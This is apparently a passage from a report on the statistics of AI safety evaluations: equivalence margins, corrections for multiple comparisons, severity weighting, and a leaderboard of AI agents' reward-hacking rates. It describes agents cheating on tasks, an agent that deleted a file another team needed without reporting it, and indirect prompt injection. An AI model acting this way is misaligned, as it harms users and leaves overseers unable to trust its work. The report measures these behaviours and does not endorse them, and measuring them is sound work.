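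Some evaluators skip the choice of Δ and report the tightest margin within which their data would show equivalence. This margin is the absolute value of the observed gap plus 1.645 standard errors. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* took this approach so that the result wouldn't depend on a margin the researchers chose. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also reports such margins, but says that they only rule out larger effects and do not establish equivalence. That reading is more accurate, because any dataset would show equivalence within a wide enough margin. The study called one result with a margin of 0.427 standard deviations inconclusive.

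For a leaderboard, the intervals also have to account for the number of comparisons. With 20 systems and 1,000 prompts, Tukey's simultaneous intervals extend 2.4 points either side of each difference in scores, so even two systems with identical scores couldn't be shown to be equivalent within two points. Showing that would take at least 1,400 prompts.

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) compared exam questions written by language models with real SAT questions on 24 criteria and counted equivalence on 19 of them as "practical similarity". A safety evaluator who adopted that rule could overlook a serious difference on any of the other five.

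When a developer updates a system, the question is usually whether the new version is worse. A non-inferiority test requires only one of the two one-sided tests, the one showing that the new version isn't worse by Δ or more. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the new version can't pass just because the evaluation had too few prompts to detect a decline.

### Exposure and severity

A gap of only 0.3 percentage points in the failure rate means 3,000 more failures per million risky requests. Most safety benchmarks have too few prompts to detect it. An evaluator would need about 20,000 independent prompts per system to detect a difference between failure rates of 1.0% and 1.3% with 80% power, even without correcting for multiple comparisons.

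A large average lead can also matter little. A system may lead because of domains that a company's users rarely touch. Claude Haiku 3.5 led the 20-model study with 86.2% but scored 45.5% on privacy and impersonation. How a company deploys the system can also change the result. On Gringras's sycophancy benchmark, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company planning to use that scaffold could choose the wrong one of these two models if it compared their scores without it.

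Gringras also estimated how reliably a composite of the four benchmarks measures differences between models. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Gringras reasonably concludes that the composite can't support a decision on whether to deploy a model, though the interval is too wide to show that the composite is useless.

Failures also differ in severity, and a failure rate counts them all equally. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a public collection of 3,607 user-reported incidents of misbehavior by AI agents. A language model classified 40.7% as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified and people probably don't post about most trivial failures, so these aren't the true proportions.

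These proportions still show how much severity could matter. If a negligible incident counted as 0, a minor one as 1, a significant one as 10 and a severe one as 100, severe incidents would account for 62% of the total harm. A system with 100 failures in these proportions would have a harm score of about 545. A system with only 60 failures, six of them severe, would score at least 600, so it would do more harm despite having 40% fewer failures. The weights are invented and a different set could reverse the result, so an evaluator should report severe failures separately as well as in any weighted total.

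### A current leaderboard

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a reward hacking benchmark, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Twenty systems have scores, and each score is the share of runs in which the system cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. This would give 125 runs per system if every scenario had one variant. The actual number probably differs, because some scores, such as 4.1%, aren't multiples of 1/125. Faisal also gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. If it is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points.

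These figures are enough for a rough verdict on some pairs. The table uses a Δ of two points, chosen only for illustration.

| Pair | Cheating rates | Gap, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8% and 62.8% | 62.0 | Astra better |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8% and 4.1% | 3.3 | Undecided |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8% and 1.1% | 0.3 | Undecided |
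| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% and 4.1% | 0.0 | Undecided |

The difference between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash can be shown to be significant without the scenario-level data. Every scenario's cheating rate must lie between 0% and 100%, so the standard error of Gemini's 62.8% average over 25 scenarios can't be more than about 10 points. Astra's standard error can't be more than about 2 points. The gap is therefore at least five standard errors, well beyond the significance cutoff for 190 pairs.

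Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 is much less certain. Even if Astra's score had no error, the lead would be about two standard errors, below Tukey's cutoff of about 3.5 for 20 systems. Matching the scores by scenario would make the comparison more precise, but the scores would have to be very strongly correlated for the lead to become significant.

The two OpenAI models differ by 0.3 points, less than half of the 0.8 points that one run in 125 represents. If Astra cheated in about one run in 125, its true rate could be almost 4%, so the data don't show which version cheats less. The tie between the two Claude models doesn't show that they are equal either, because with standard errors of 1.7 points each and a correlation of 0.5, the 90% interval for their difference would extend about 2.8 points in each direction.

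The charts and their data are free to reuse and, according to Faisal, include results per model and per environment. An evaluator could therefore run a blocked ANOVA with the 11 environments as blocks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents a company from checking whether the scenarios resemble its own tasks. Xu and colleagues point out that private items don't remove the winner's curse, because it comes from sampling error.

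The reward hacking score also doesn't distinguish trivial from serious cheating. Faisal describes an example in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Other shortcuts may do no lasting damage.

The ranking also depends on which hazard is tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A company whose agents browse the open web may care more about prompt injection than about reward hacking.

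A fourfold advantage on a single attempt may offer little protection against a persistent attacker. The tracker puts the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 1.4% for Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If repeated attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon. After 200 attempts, the chances would be 94% and almost 100%. Real attempts aren't independent, so these numbers are only illustrative.

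### Filtering with tests or replacing them

Statisticians and evaluators disagree about whether significance tests should remain part of this process. Some argue that a test is a useful minimum filter, because a leaderboard with 20 systems has 190 pairwise gaps and readers will find patterns in them whether or not they are real. Fixing a corrected test in advance also makes it harder for an evaluator to highlight only the gaps that support a preferred conclusion. The *Alignment Leaderboard* uses its corrected tests this way, and acknowledges that significance alone doesn't show whether a difference matters.

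The other view is that evaluators should replace the tests with estimates and confidence intervals. The null hypothesis of exactly no difference is rarely plausible for two different systems, so a significant result often shows only that the evaluation was large. Partly for this reason, Arawjo puts confidence intervals and effect sizes first, but keeps p-values in the evalstats software because many researchers and publication venues expect them. Users can turn the p-values off.

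For safety, the strongest argument against reporting only significant results is that it can hide a possible increase in failures. Suppose an update raises a system's failure rate from 1% to 2% in an evaluation with 500 prompts per version. The difference isn't significant (p ≈ 0.19), so an evaluator who reports only significant results would say that safety hadn't changed. But the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.5. A 2.5-point rise would mean 25,000 more failures per million risky requests, which is a good reason to run more prompts before releasing the update.

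Confidence intervals for many pairs of systems need the same correction as the tests, and a developer can choose a convenient margin for practical superiority, Δ, after seeing the results. Publishing simultaneous intervals with a Δ fixed in advance addresses both problems. These intervals keep the tests' protection against false positives, since a difference is significant whenever its interval excludes zero, and a company with a stricter margin can apply its own.
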